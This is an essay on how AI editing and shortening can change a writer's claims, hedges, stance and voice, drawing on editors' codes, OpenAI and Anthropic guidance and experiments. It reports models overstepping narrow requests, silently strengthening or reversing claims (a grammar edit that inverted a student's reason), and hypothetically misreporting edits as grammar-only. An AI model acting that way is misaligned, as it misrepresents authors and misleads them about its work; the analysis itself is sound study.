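# What an AI assistant should preserve when it edits or shortens a user's writing

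## The parts of a text that editing and shortening can change

People often ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to correct, polish or shorten something they wrote. The edited version usually reads better than the draft, but it can also differ in substance. The assistant may drop a "perhaps" or turn an objection into a balanced remark, so an author who wanted only cleaner prose gets a text that takes a slightly different position.

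People very often ask AI assistants to edit text. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified about 175,000 prompts that people sent to M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant, in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that writing is still among its leading uses.

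### An example: the library paragraph

Suppose a member of a library committee writes this for the next meeting:

> The committee plans to close the library on weekday mornings and open at weekends instead. Our chair says weekends will bring in more people, and he is probably right. I still oppose the plan, because weekday mornings may matter more to people whose homes are cold. I can't prove this, because I have visitor counts for only six weeks. But I think we should judge a library by its emptiest hour rather than its busiest. A full room on a Saturday would only confirm that people like libraries. If four people are sitting by the radiator at half past nine on a Tuesday, we should ask where else they would go.

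She asks for a version of 40 words. This one keeps her case:

> I oppose the weekend plan, even if it brings in more people. Weekday mornings may matter more to people whose homes are cold. I have only six weeks of counts, but we should judge a library by its emptiest hour.

This one has the same length, reads smoothly and loses it:

> Moving our opening hours to weekends will bring more people into the library, but vulnerable residents depend on weekday mornings, as visitor counts confirm. The committee should weigh both needs and make sure everyone feels welcome.

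The smooth version stays on topic, and a colleague who had not seen the draft would have no reason to object to it. Breaking her paragraph into its parts helps explain what went wrong.

| Part | What it is | In her paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Something the author puts forward as true or right | Weekday mornings may matter more to some people |
| Stance | Her position for, against or neutral on a stated claim, and how strongly she holds it | "I still oppose the plan" |
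| Hedge | A word or phrase that weakens a claim's certainty | "may", "probably" |
| Scope limit | A phrase that restricts a claim to certain people, places, times or data | "people whose homes are cold", "only six weeks" |
| Attribution | Words that tell the reader whose claim it is | "Our chair says" |
| Reason | What she offers in support of a claim | The emptiest hour is the fair test of a library |
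| Voice | The recurring choices of word, sentence and tone by which readers recognize a writer | Short blunt sentences, the radiator, the dry "which we knew" |

Much of this vocabulary comes from linguistics. For *Stance and engagement*, Hyland (2005) studied 240 research articles from eight disciplines and interviewed academics about how they write. He says a hedge marks a writer's "decision to withhold complete commitment to a proposition". It also leaves readers room to disagree, so removing one changes how the author treats her readers as well as how sure she sounds. Words like "clearly" and "obviously", which Hyland calls boosters, express certainty and leave less room for disagreement. Hyland counts voice as part of stance, but it is better to separate the two when judging edits, because an assistant can keep the committee member's opposition in wording that none of her friends would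 recognize, or keep her jokes and drop the opposition.

Her paragraph is also easier to distort than most, for two reasons. Her opposition is a dissenting claim, since the rest of the committee disagrees with her. Her emptiest-hour test is an idiosyncratic argument, one that few other writers on the subject would give. Most people who defend weekday mornings would probably mention pensioners or parents with small children, so an editor who has never met her argument could easily mistake it for an error.

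### Four kinds of change

The smooth version makes all four of the changes that matter here. It omits the emptiest-hour argument and the four people by the radiator. It weakens her opposition to a request that the committee "weigh both needs". It strengthens "may matter more" to "are a vital lifeline", and presents the visitor counts as confirmation of her point, though she mentioned them to admit how little she knew. It also replaces "people whose homes are cold" with "vulnerable residents", a larger and vaguer group, and replaces her own argument with a wish that everyone should feel welcome.

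To check whether a rewrite has strengthened a claim, Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, proposes looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. If a passage gives a mineral's water content as "roughly 1.5 percent" and an editor writes "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 fits the first and contradicts the second. The editor can see this problem without knowing the true value. Changing "some streams" to "all streams" or "often" to "always" strengthens a claim in the same way. In the library case, her sentence allows for the possibility that weekday mornings matter no more to people in cold homes than to anyone else, but "a vital lifeline" hardly does.

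The test also works in reverse. A rewrite has weakened a claim if it permits something the source rules out. For example, a committee member who will vote for the plan could sign the smooth version but not the original. A rewrite that replaces a claim with a different one tends to fail in both directions. The test is less useful for checking reasons, since dropping an argument can leave the conclusion as strong as before, and it can't detect changes in voice.

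The four kinds also overlap. Deleting a hedge, for example, is an omission that also strengthens the claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. A radiology report described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone as possibly due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. A small open model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence, dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease. Belem and colleagues measure the change in certainty by subtracting the old text's certainty from the new text's, so a positive number means strengthening and a negative one means weakening. A change from "may" to "is" is easy to classify, but many real edits are harder, and readers do not always agree on the direction of the change. When 129 people judged which of two versions sounded more certain, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale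 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Good prose makes these changes harder to spot. Kaliutau changed one word in each of 80 passages and asked four language models whether the meaning had survived. The models wrongly approved passages more often when another model had also reworded the sentences around that word, by between 23 and 60 percentage points depending on the judge. One model approved a passage while noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The rewording sometimes changed other things too, so the figures do not isolate the effect of fluent phrasing. They still suggest that an overall impression of sameness is a poor test, and that someone has to check the hedges and limits one by one.

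The version that keeps her case also leaves things out. It omits the chair, so her concession is no longer a reply to anyone. It also omits the radiator, and with it most of her voice. Some loss like this is hard to avoid at 40 words.

### From proofreading to rewriting

How much an editor may change depends on what the author asked for. Requests range from fixing spelling, grammar and flow to cutting repetition, reordering paragraphs or rewriting the whole piece. In a light edit, the author asks for corrections or polish but not for changes to content. A substantive edit may also change the content, order or argument. Professional editors divide this range into more specific, named levels of service.

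Few users ask only for the lightest kind of editing. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) studied people who wrote stories with access to an AI tool. The first of its two studies classed 38% of requests as editing, which included condensing, restructuring and partial edits, and only 3% as spelling or grammar checks. Story writers may not be typical, but many editing requests seem to fall in the middle of the range, where the user hasn't said whether the content may change.

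Researchers disagree about which edits preserve meaning. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022), which is based on 4,018 edits that people made to real documents, classifies changes to fluency, clarity, coherence and style as meaning-preserving. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of such classifications, describes a widely used scheme that is stricter. It treats grammar, spelling and formatting as surface edits, but counts simplification, including the removal of redundancy, as a change of meaning. The same cut could therefore count as a clarity edit that preserves meaning in the first scheme and as a simplification that changes it in the second.

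The library paragraph gives some support to the stricter scheme. "Judge it by its emptiest" states the writer's argument, but an editor looking for redundancy might cut it because it seems to repeat the sentence before it. That earlier sentence only rejects the busiest hour as a test, and leaves open others such as the average hour, the number of loans, or the cost per visitor.

Evidence from programming suggests that models interpret narrow requests broadly. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs in which five leading models fixed a nearly correct program but changed far more of it than the fix needed, for instance by wrapping a function in defensive checks. The models behaved as if they had been asked for robust code, and an explicit instruction to preserve the original helped. Prose may be different, but an assistant could similarly try to write a good essay when the user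 only wants her commas fixed.

### Why shortening is different

A perfect light edit could leave every part in the table intact, but even a perfect shortening has to change some of them. The committee member's paragraph has 111 words and she asked for 40, so the assistant has to remove nearly two thirds of it and decide what to cut first.

Hedges and scope limits are easy to lose because most of them are grammatically optional. A sentence still reads smoothly without "only" or "probably". Belem and colleagues point out that leaving out hedges may also make a text shorter, so a model under pressure to save words has a reason to drop them that is unrelated to certainty. Examples and asides are also easy to cut, but they often carry the writer's voice. A safer approach would cut repetition first, then trim wording, then illustrations, and leave the stance, the limits on the main claim and the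 central reason until last.

Shortening a text differs from summarizing it. A shortened text is still the author's own, so a committee member's statement still reads "I oppose the plan" under her name. A summary describes the text from outside ("one member opposes the plan"), and its readers know that somebody else wrote the original. A mistake in a summary misreports her, while a mistake in a shortened version appears to the committee as her own statement.

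Human abridgers keep to this distinction. *AbLit* (Roemmele, Shaffer and colleagues, 2023) compares ten classic English novels with abridged versions by one writer, Emma Laybourn. She says of her versions, "These are not summaries", and aims at "keeping the style intact". In the chapters that the researchers checked most closely, she removed about 42% of the original words, and about 94% of the words in her versions came from the original. She cut grammatical words and content words in roughly the same proportions as they occur in the books, which suggests that she did not shorten them by stripping out small words. Her task was easier than that of the committee member's assistant, because she could keep more than half of each book, but her versions show how little new wording a careful abridgement needs. By contrast, 18 of the 40 words in the smooth library version appear nowhere in the committee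 member's paragraph.

### How a model produces an edit

A language model asked to edit a draft usually writes the whole text again, including the sentences that end up unchanged. Any sentence can therefore change, even one the user never mentioned.

*Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* (2022), a tutorial, describes systems that predict a list of edits to the source and apply them, instead of rewriting the whole text. In *Reviser* (2026), Diab built a small model that moves a cursor through the draft, inserting and deleting as it goes, so it doesn't have to output unchanged text. It scored better overall on one standard editing test, but an ordinary rewriting model of the same size was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone.

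Assistants can also use tools that search for a phrase and replace it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the documents came out slightly worse than when the models regenerated them. The tools were simple and the tasks were heavy restructuring jobs over 20 steps, which is very different from polishing a paragraph, so better tools might well help. They also found that most of the damage from weaker models was missing content, while the damage from the strongest models of early 2026 was mostly content that was still there but wrong. This may matter more for authors, because an author who skims the result for gaps will miss content that is present but wrong.

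### What the author meant

All these distinctions depend on authorial intent, which is what the author wanted the text to say and do, as she would state it. An author revising her own draft can compare it with what she had in mind, but an assistant has only the draft and the request, which often gives little detail. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes undergraduates who typed "make it shorter and more concise" or "dont say improved, make it like worked or somethin better". The second student at least identified the word to change. Students often sent many such prompts in a row about a single passage, so some were presumably working out what they wanted by rejecting ChatGPT's versions.

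Hyland notes that a writer can express a position by not drawing an obvious conclusion. The committee member never says that her colleagues don't care about poor people, though a reader might infer it. She may have left it out because she has to work with them, but an assistant trying to sharpen her argument might add it.

A hedge also doesn't always match the author's private doubt. One sociologist whom Hyland interviewed wanted to sound strong and committed in print "even when I'm uncertain". If the committee member is like that, she might be glad to see "may" go. Only she can say, and it is difficult for researchers to get authors to say it in a form that can be scored. An assistant with a one-line request has less information than those researchers, but it does have her draft. Unless she says otherwise, the "may" she wrote there is probably the best available evidence of what she meant.

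## What editors' codes and AI developers' documents require

Professional editors have long worked on texts whose meaning they could only partly check, and their organisations have written rules for this. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that describe how their assistants should behave, each with a short passage that applies to editing. These rules are good evidence of what people expect from an editor, but experiments are needed to find out what editors and assistants actually do.

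### Agreeing on the scope before editing

The *Code of Practice* of the Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP), a professional body for editors in Britain, distinguishes three levels of copyediting. At the middle level, the editor may change the structure and rephrase the text to make it clearer, but not rewrite it. Rewriting belongs to the heaviest level, substantive or development editing, which CIEP describes as work for authors who mainly supply information and may have little experience of writing. At both levels, the publisher must first agree the work with the author. Moving the committee member's concession about her chair to the end of the paragraph would be middle-level editing, while replacing her emptiest-hour test with a case about pensioners would be rewriting.

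The Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading* sets more detailed limits. A copyeditor corrects language but does not write new content, shorten the text or rewrite it to unify its voice. Copyeditors restructure only where a sentence needs it to be clear and grammatical. If they notice a problem of substance, the team decides what to do about it, and any rewriting after that requires another copyedit.

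By this standard, shortening isn't copyediting. However, the University of Edinburgh's *Guide to copy editing* (2022) lists removing "wasted words or repetition" among the aims of copyediting, and also tells editors to avoid changing the meaning of a sentence. These instructions can conflict, since a hedge such as "probably" can look like a wasted word.

There is more agreement about voice. Edinburgh asks its editors to keep the original writer's voice as far as they can. IPEd (2023), the professional body for editors in Australia and New Zealand, lists voice and tone under their own heading in its standards, separate from clarity and grammar. Australian government copyeditors comment on inconsistencies in voice instead of correcting them.

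The Center for Engaged Learning's *How the Sausage Gets Made*, an article on the ethics of academic editing, describes a duty to protect the author's "voice and independence". It also describes duties to the audience and to the publisher, whose standards and mission editors have to serve. A company that builds a writing tool on an AI model can end up in the publisher's position, so a chat assistant can face similar competing duties.

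### Marked changes and author queries

Copyeditors usually use tracked changes in Microsoft Word so that the author can see every edit. *This is copyediting*, an editor's explanation of the job for clients, explains that they do this because in most cases the client has to approve the changes and takes final responsibility for the content. The editor uses comments to explain complicated changes, give the source for a corrected fact, and ask the author what an unclear passage means. A comment that asks about a doubtful passage instead of silently changing it is called an author query.

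For the library paragraph, an editor might usefully ask, "You reject the busiest hour as a test. Do you also reject the average hour?" The committee member can answer with one word, and her text stays unchanged until she does. The query also protects her from an editor who mistakes her unusual argument for an error.

Queries take time. CIEP notes that a publisher may not want the editor to deal with the author directly, and the author's answers can lead to another round of edits. An assistant in a chat has much less of this problem, because the author is usually waiting for the reply. But it can still ask too many questions. Someone who wanted her commas fixed won't want eight questions about her hedges.

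For larger changes, the Center for Engaged Learning borrows a distinction between coaching and modeling from the editor Scott Norton. An editor who coaches explains the strengths and weaknesses of a piece and lets the author try out the changes, while one who models mocks up part of the revised manuscript to show the author what the editor has in mind. Similarly, when a user asks for a stronger essay, an assistant could rewrite one paragraph and check with the user before editing the rest.

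Editors work under tighter limits when readers will use the text to judge its author. The *Code of Ethics* of Capstone Editing, an Australian company that edits for postgraduate students, follows IPEd guidelines for research theses. The guidelines restrict editors to copyediting and proofreading, presumably because examiners want to assess the student's own argument.

CIEP's *Membership Codes* also provide for complaints against editors, and a serious one can end in the loss of membership. CIEP (2024) recommends asking whether the editor has made the text fit for purpose "within the limits of their brief". CIEP doesn't judge editors by the share of errors they catch, partly because some errors are a matter of opinion. Most people who paste a paragraph into a chat window don't write a brief, so AI developers have had to supply a default one.

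### OpenAI's rule against overstepping

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Among the risks it lists is an assistant deleting all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop". A milder version of this risk arises when a user asks for a paragraph to be cleaned up, because the assistant could delete content the user wanted to keep.

The version of October 27, 2025 has a section called "Avoid overstepping", which covers requests to "transform" a text, such as by translating, annotating or reformatting it. The assistant should leave alone anything that the user or developer (a customer who builds software on OpenAI's models) didn't ask it to change. In a chat, the assistant may also want to point out other changes the text needs. If the output goes straight into a program, the assistant should follow the instruction without adding comments.

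OpenAI illustrates the rule with a short function that is supposed to find the smallest number in a list. The function starts with a minimum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a smaller number. Given the list 3, 5, 8, it finds no number below 0, so it returns 0, which isn't in the list. The developer asks only for type labels, which state what kind of data each variable holds, and wants only the code back. In the approved answer, the model adds the labels, changes 0 to 0.0 to match its label, and leaves the bug in place. OpenAI counts changing the starting value to infinity as a violation, even though that would make the function work.

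When a user makes the same request in a chat, the approved code is identical, bug included, but the model adds two notes. In the first, it reports the change from 0 to 0.0. In the second, it warns that the code may contain a bug, explains when the bug would show up, and suggests a fix in case the user wants the smallest number actually in the list. This is very close to an author query, because the model makes the one change the request needs, discloses it, and leaves the rest to the user.

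OpenAI's rule is harder to apply to prose than to code. A programmer can add type labels without affecting what a function does, but an editor can't polish a sentence without changing its words. If the committee member asks for a paragraph that "reads better", she is asking for new wording, and the rule doesn't settle whether she wants hedges such as "may" replaced. For most of the transformations OpenAI lists, everybody would expect the content to stay the same.

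In OpenAI's order of authority, "Avoid overstepping" is a user-level default, which users and developers can override only by saying so. Context alone can override weaker defaults, called guidelines. In principle, then, a model shouldn't infer from a draft's academic tone that its author would welcome a better argument. It still has some room to infer what the author wants, because under the same section the assistant should also address "implied intent" within reason.

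Developers' instructions outrank users' instructions. A company could tell the model behind its writing tool to make every text upbeat, and users might never see that instruction. A publisher's house style can also override an author's preferences, but the author can usually read it.

The rule against overstepping is older than the 2025 text. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, lists "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" among the defaults, along with "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The notes mention no change to the overstepping rule, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't list. The August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect what a model does with a mistaken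 draft.

These requirements don't show how the models actually behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec partly descriptive and partly a target, and does not claim that OpenAI's models already meet it perfectly.

### Anthropic's rule about reading a request

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its assistant Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal a reading.

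OpenAI's rule leads to the same result for that essay, but it starts from what the user asked for, while Anthropic's starts from what the user most plausibly wants. The difference matters when the request is vague. If the committee member writes "make this stronger", OpenAI's rule protects her hedges only weakly, because she has arguably asked for a change in strength. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude has to work out whether she wants firmer prose or firmer claims, and should ask her if it really can't tell. OpenAI also encourages clarifying questions in chats, so the two assistants might end up doing the same thing.

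The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that it relies on the model's prediction of what the author wants. A model trained on many conventional essays may well predict that she would prefer a conventional argument. Askell and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they warn Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want.

Several of Anthropic's coding examples also apply to editing prose. When asked to fix one bug, Claude should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them. It should keep to the programming language the user chose, even if the user never mentioned it. An author's British spelling or short sentences seem like similar unstated preferences. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

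Claude can hand back a sentence it believes is false without breaking the honesty norms set out by Askell and colleagues, which apply only to sincere assertions, meaning claims that Claude makes in its own voice. Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay on request, and an essay that it polishes for somebody else is presumably even further from being its own assertion.

Claude's summary of its changes, however, is a sincere assertion, so Askell and colleagues' honesty norms apply to it even where they don't apply to the edited text. Under these norms, Claude should not create false impressions, even by selective emphasis. If it changes "may matter" to "matters" and tells the author that it only fixed the grammar, it has misled her.

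Askell and colleagues also give a reason for restraint that editors' codes have had little cause to consider. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and they want to avoid "a homogenization of views". A human editor who favours the pensioners argument might spoil a few committee papers a year, while an assistant that favours it could spoil papers on library hours all over the country. They are discussing Claude's influence on the people it talks to, but the argument applies at least as well to edits, because the author's readers will take the changed view for hers.

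Anthropic, OpenAI or both may train their models on a more specific editing rule that outsiders can't see. Anthropic uses some narrower guidelines mainly in training and doesn't publish them widely, and OpenAI acknowledges that the public Model Spec may leave out details.

### When a draft contains something wrong or offensive

An assistant that finds a problem outside the request can correct it silently, flag it, or leave it alone. Flagging is usually the best default in a chat because it informs the author and leaves the decision to them. Each of the other two options is sometimes better.

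A copyeditor would probably correct a small factual error and mark the change, even though such errors seem the best candidates for silent correction. Suppose the committee member had cited the Public Libraries and Museums Act of 1946. The British act dates from 1964, so she has almost certainly swapped two digits and would hardly want to discuss it. But the assistant can be wrong too, particularly about things only she knows, such as how many weeks of counts she has. If it silently introduces an error there, she may not notice before the meeting.

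One section of OpenAI's rules says the assistant should make sure that all factual claims about the world are correct, while "Avoid overstepping", which has the same level of authority, tells it to leave the text as it is. The code example suggests that the model should keep the user's incorrect date, 1946, and add a note telling her it is wrong. But if she copies the paragraph without reading the note, the committee will get the wrong date.

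Leaving an error alone, without a note, makes most sense when the text has to stay faithful to something else. For example, a journalist polishing an article that quotes a politician's false claim wants the quotation to match what the politician said. The same goes for a transcript that a program will store as a record.

A claim that the assistant would dispute is a harder case than a wrong date, because the author may have thought about it for longer than the assistant has. When a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, which OpenAI assumes by default include truth-seeking, OpenAI wants the assistant to point out the discrepancy briefly and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the approved reply mentions the scientific consensus and adds, "I'm not here to persuade you!" In an edit, that would mean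 adding a single note and leaving the author's claim in the text.

The best argument against even a single note is that only writers who disagree with the majority would get one. Over many drafts, that could put some pressure on them to conform. A reasonable limit would be for the assistant to flag a claim only when it can point to something the author can check, and not merely because most people think otherwise.

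Flagging can also interfere with the work. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has decided to quit and wants a resignation letter that is professional but shows they are "tired of missing out on promotions". In the approved reply, the assistant withholds the letter and reminds the user of a plan to save for a home. OpenAI rejects the reply that simply provides the letter because it ignores the user's larger ambitions. The rejected letter expresses gratitude and describes the user as having "felt limited in advancement opportunities", which is much milder than the user's own words. OpenAI doesn't mention the softening in its comment. The user did ask for a professional tone, and this is drafting rather than editing, but the example shows how easily a weakened stance can go unnoticed.

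Suppose the committee member had called the Saturday visitors freeloaders who only come for the toilets, and asked for help with her commas. There is a strong case for leaving the insult in, because it is her opinion, it will go out under her name, and her colleagues would learn something true about her by reading it. OpenAI's section "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content" also supports leaving it in. Askell and colleagues are more cautious about helping with objectionable material, but they also hold Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. By that reasoning, Claude would be more responsible for softening her insult than for fixing her commas.

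Flagging a phrase helps when the author may not know how it will sound, for example because she is writing in her second language. Some texts, such as threats, are bad enough that an assistant should refuse to work on them. Openly refusing treats the author better than changing her text without telling her, because she still has her own text and knows that the assistant declined to edit it.

A hedge can also hide a weak argument. "Weekday mornings may matter more to people whose homes are cold" could be a careful statement of what the writer knows, or a way of making a point she can't support. The assistant has almost no reason to correct it silently, because without "may" the sentence claims more than she did, and the assistant can't supply the missing evidence without inventing it. In a light edit it should probably leave the sentence alone, though in a substantive edit it would be worth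 asking her what the claim is based on.

The developers' documents offer little guidance on hedges in a user's text. Askell and colleagues want Claude to express the right amount of confidence in its own claims, and OpenAI asks the same of its assistant. OpenAI also has its models present a balanced perspective by default, and in one example the assistant stops only after the user complains, "I don't want to hear about both sides!" These habits are sensible when an assistant is answering questions, but a model that carried them into editing might add a hedge where the author was blunt, or ask a committee to "weigh both needs" when the author meant to oppose the plan. Whether this is why models soften texts is an open question.

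### What to cut first

These rules help least with shortening. When the committee member asks for 40 words, she is asking the assistant to remove most of her paragraph, so it can't use a rule against unrequested changes to decide what to cut. Anthropic's essay example concerns flow, which an editor can improve without cutting substance. The Australian manual excludes shortening from copyediting, and removing repetition, as Edinburgh advises, won't reduce a tightly written paragraph to a third of its length.

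OpenAI's rule can be extended to cover part of this case. The user asked for fewer words, not a different position, so the assistant may omit things but shouldn't strengthen, weaken or replace what remains. This rules out "as visitor counts confirm" in the smooth version. But it doesn't settle whether the assistant should drop the chair's prediction or the six weeks of counts, and some omissions themselves strengthen a claim. A fuller rule would need an order of priority for what to keep.

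When the best answer won't fit the requested format, OpenAI says the assistant should normally give the best answer it can within that format, so it would usually keep to a word limit even if that meant leaving out a caveat. In a chat, the assistant could still add a line outside the 40 words, such as "I left out your chair's prediction and the people by the radiator." She could then decide whether to restore either.

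### What tests of the rules can show

OpenAI has built a test of how well models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 "focus areas", each an important clause in the document. Each conversation has a short rubric defining compliance in that case. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times from 1 to 7, and a response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, passed 72% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

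These figures provide very little evidence about editing. The test has fewer than three conversations per focus area on average, so probably only a handful test the overstepping rule. Guo and Wolfe call the test a "low-resolution view", warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and note that the conversations are simple and everyday.

Scores for parts of the document don't help much either. OpenAI puts "Avoid overstepping" in the section "Do the best work", where GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by almost 30 percentage points. In a sample run that accompanies the code for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the small model GPT-4o mini passed 39% of the time in this section, its lowest score across the five sections. But the section also covers factual accuracy and creativity, and OpenAI's standard for creativity rewards additions. In its example, a user wants a tweet about 40% off baked goods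 for Mother's Day. The approved answers add croissants and cronuts, and the rejected one is faulted for only repeating what the user provided. A model could therefore raise its score for the section by adding more material, even if that made it a worse editor.

Anyone with the code can run just the conversations for a single focus area. OpenAI sampled each model 20 times per conversation for its published results, which reduces the noise in each score but doesn't show how the model would edit other paragraphs. The grader may also be a weak point. Kaliutau found lapses in model judges, so a rubric would have to name the specific hedge that an edit might remove.

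It is less clear how other developers want their models to treat a user's prose. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models from six companies, including Google, Meta and DeepSeek, with 2,360 prompts based on developers' published guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the then-current version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions and relatively badly at avoiding political manipulation. Both abilities could matter to an author with an unpopular view, but neither measures whether an edit preserves that view.

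## Experiments comparing model edits with authors' own revisions

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit drafts of 86 essays and compared the results with the writers' own revisions. The models changed the essays far more than the writers did. The researchers conclude that models alter a text's meaning even when the user asks only for grammar corrections. One of their examples shows this clearly, but their appendix suggests that a plain grammar request changes an essay much less than their main results imply.

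### The essays and the instructions

The essays come from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), a collection built for research on revision. The researchers asked 86 people at two universities in Pittsburgh, most of them students, to write an opinion piece for a local newspaper about whether self-driving cars are good for society. Everyone read the same background article and had to explain both sides before choosing one. A few days later, an expert sent each writer a short list of strengths and weaknesses, and the writer produced a second draft. Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the second drafts show how people revised without a chatbot.

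Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, which are smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used five instructions: general revision, "minimal" edits, grammar edits only, expansion, and completion, which meant finishing the essay with the draft as its first paragraph. The prompts for the main results also included the expert's feedback, and the appendix adds versions without it.

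### Two ways to measure a change

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the library committee member's draft is at (0.2, 0.7). A version with corrected commas might be at (0.2, 0.69), 0.01 away, and the smooth version at (0.5, 0.3), 0.5 away.

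The change from draft to edit also has a direction. If a model's edits move many people's drafts the same way, the model is making a similar change to each draft, whatever its author argued. This alone doesn't make the texts more alike, because drafts that all move the same distance in the same direction stay just as far apart.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It averages the two sets of word frequencies, measures how far each text is from that average, and takes the mean of the two results:

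JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here P and Q are the word frequencies of the two texts, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(w) × log₂(P(w)/M(w)) over every word w in the text. Two texts with identical frequencies score 0, and two with no words in common score 1.

For example, changing "weekday mornings may matter" to "weekday mornings clearly matter" scores 0.25. Each word makes up a quarter of its text, and the three shared words add nothing to the score. "May" has a frequency of 1/4 in the draft and 1/8 in the average of the two texts, so it adds 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 0.25 for the draft. "Clearly" adds the same for the edited text, and the score is the mean of the two. Changing "may" to "might" would also score 0.25, though it hardly affects the claim. Changing "benefits outweigh drawbacks" to "drawbacks outweigh benefits" would score 0 because the words are the same, though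 it reverses the claim.

Some software reports the square root of this number, and Abdulhai and colleagues call their averages distances, so their values are safer for comparing edits than for estimating what share of the words changed.

### How much the models changed

The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on this measure. Claude-haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and gpt-5-mini changed the vocabulary most, with many essays above 0.7.

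The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%, while the students' revisions typically changed each word class by less than 5%. Even under the "minimal" instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. Many pronouns in an opinion piece are probably "I", "we" and "you", so cutting that many is likely to make the writer less visible.

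On the embedding plots, the students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays farther, and all three models moved them in roughly the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. This is good evidence that the edits depended more on the models than on the essays, but weaker evidence that the opinions in the essays changed, because embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. For example, if a model removed the slang and jokes from 86 essays, they could all move the same way without any change to their claims.

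Abdulhai and colleagues describe the shared direction as a move towards support for self-driving cars. They base this on examples and don't report how many of the 86 essays changed sides. In one essay they print in full, a student argues that self-driving cars will do more harm than good, and all five gpt-5-mini versions remain critical of the cars. Because the essays cover only one topic, it is also hard to tell whether the models move essays towards support for this technology, towards support for new technology in general, or just towards a more formal kind of essay.

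### A grammar edit that reversed the author's reason

One student argued that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The sentence has no obvious grammatical error, but Claude-haiku, given the grammar instruction, dropped "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

The edit swaps the two sides of the comparison, so the reason now counts against the conclusion it is supposed to support. It also deletes "perhaps", which makes the conclusion more certain. It adds that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns a doubt about whether the cars are worthwhile into a question of timing. In the previous sentence, the student predicted "lingering tension" while the cars were being introduced. The edit makes the tension last until production costs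 fall, a condition the student's sentence doesn't include.

An author could easily miss the reversal, because the words "America is not ready" are still there and the new sentence reads well. The change also goes beyond correcting grammar. Expert feedback might explain the added material about costs and efficiency, but it can't explain why the model reversed the student's reason.

### Grammar-only and "minimal" edits

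The prompt for the "minimal" edits in Abdulhai and colleagues' appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," although they describe it as asking for necessary corrections only. A human editor would probably take that prompt as permission to rewrite everything, and the models did rewrite heavily. With feedback, their "minimal" edits averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 on the word-frequency measure, higher than claude-haiku's general revisions. The 31 to 56% fall in pronouns therefore shows the effect of asking for a rewrite of similar length, and it isn't evidence that models ignore requests for restraint.

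The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is much closer to a light edit. The table shows the size of the embedding shift for the two models with the most complete figures. MiniLM and Gemini are embedding models with different scales, so only rows that use the same embedding are comparable.

| Instruction | Expert feedback | Embedding | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
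| Grammar | No | Gemini | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Grammar | Yes | Gemini | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Grammar | No | MiniLM | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| "Minimal" | No | MiniLM | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| "Minimal" | Yes | MiniLM | 0.312 | 0.294 |

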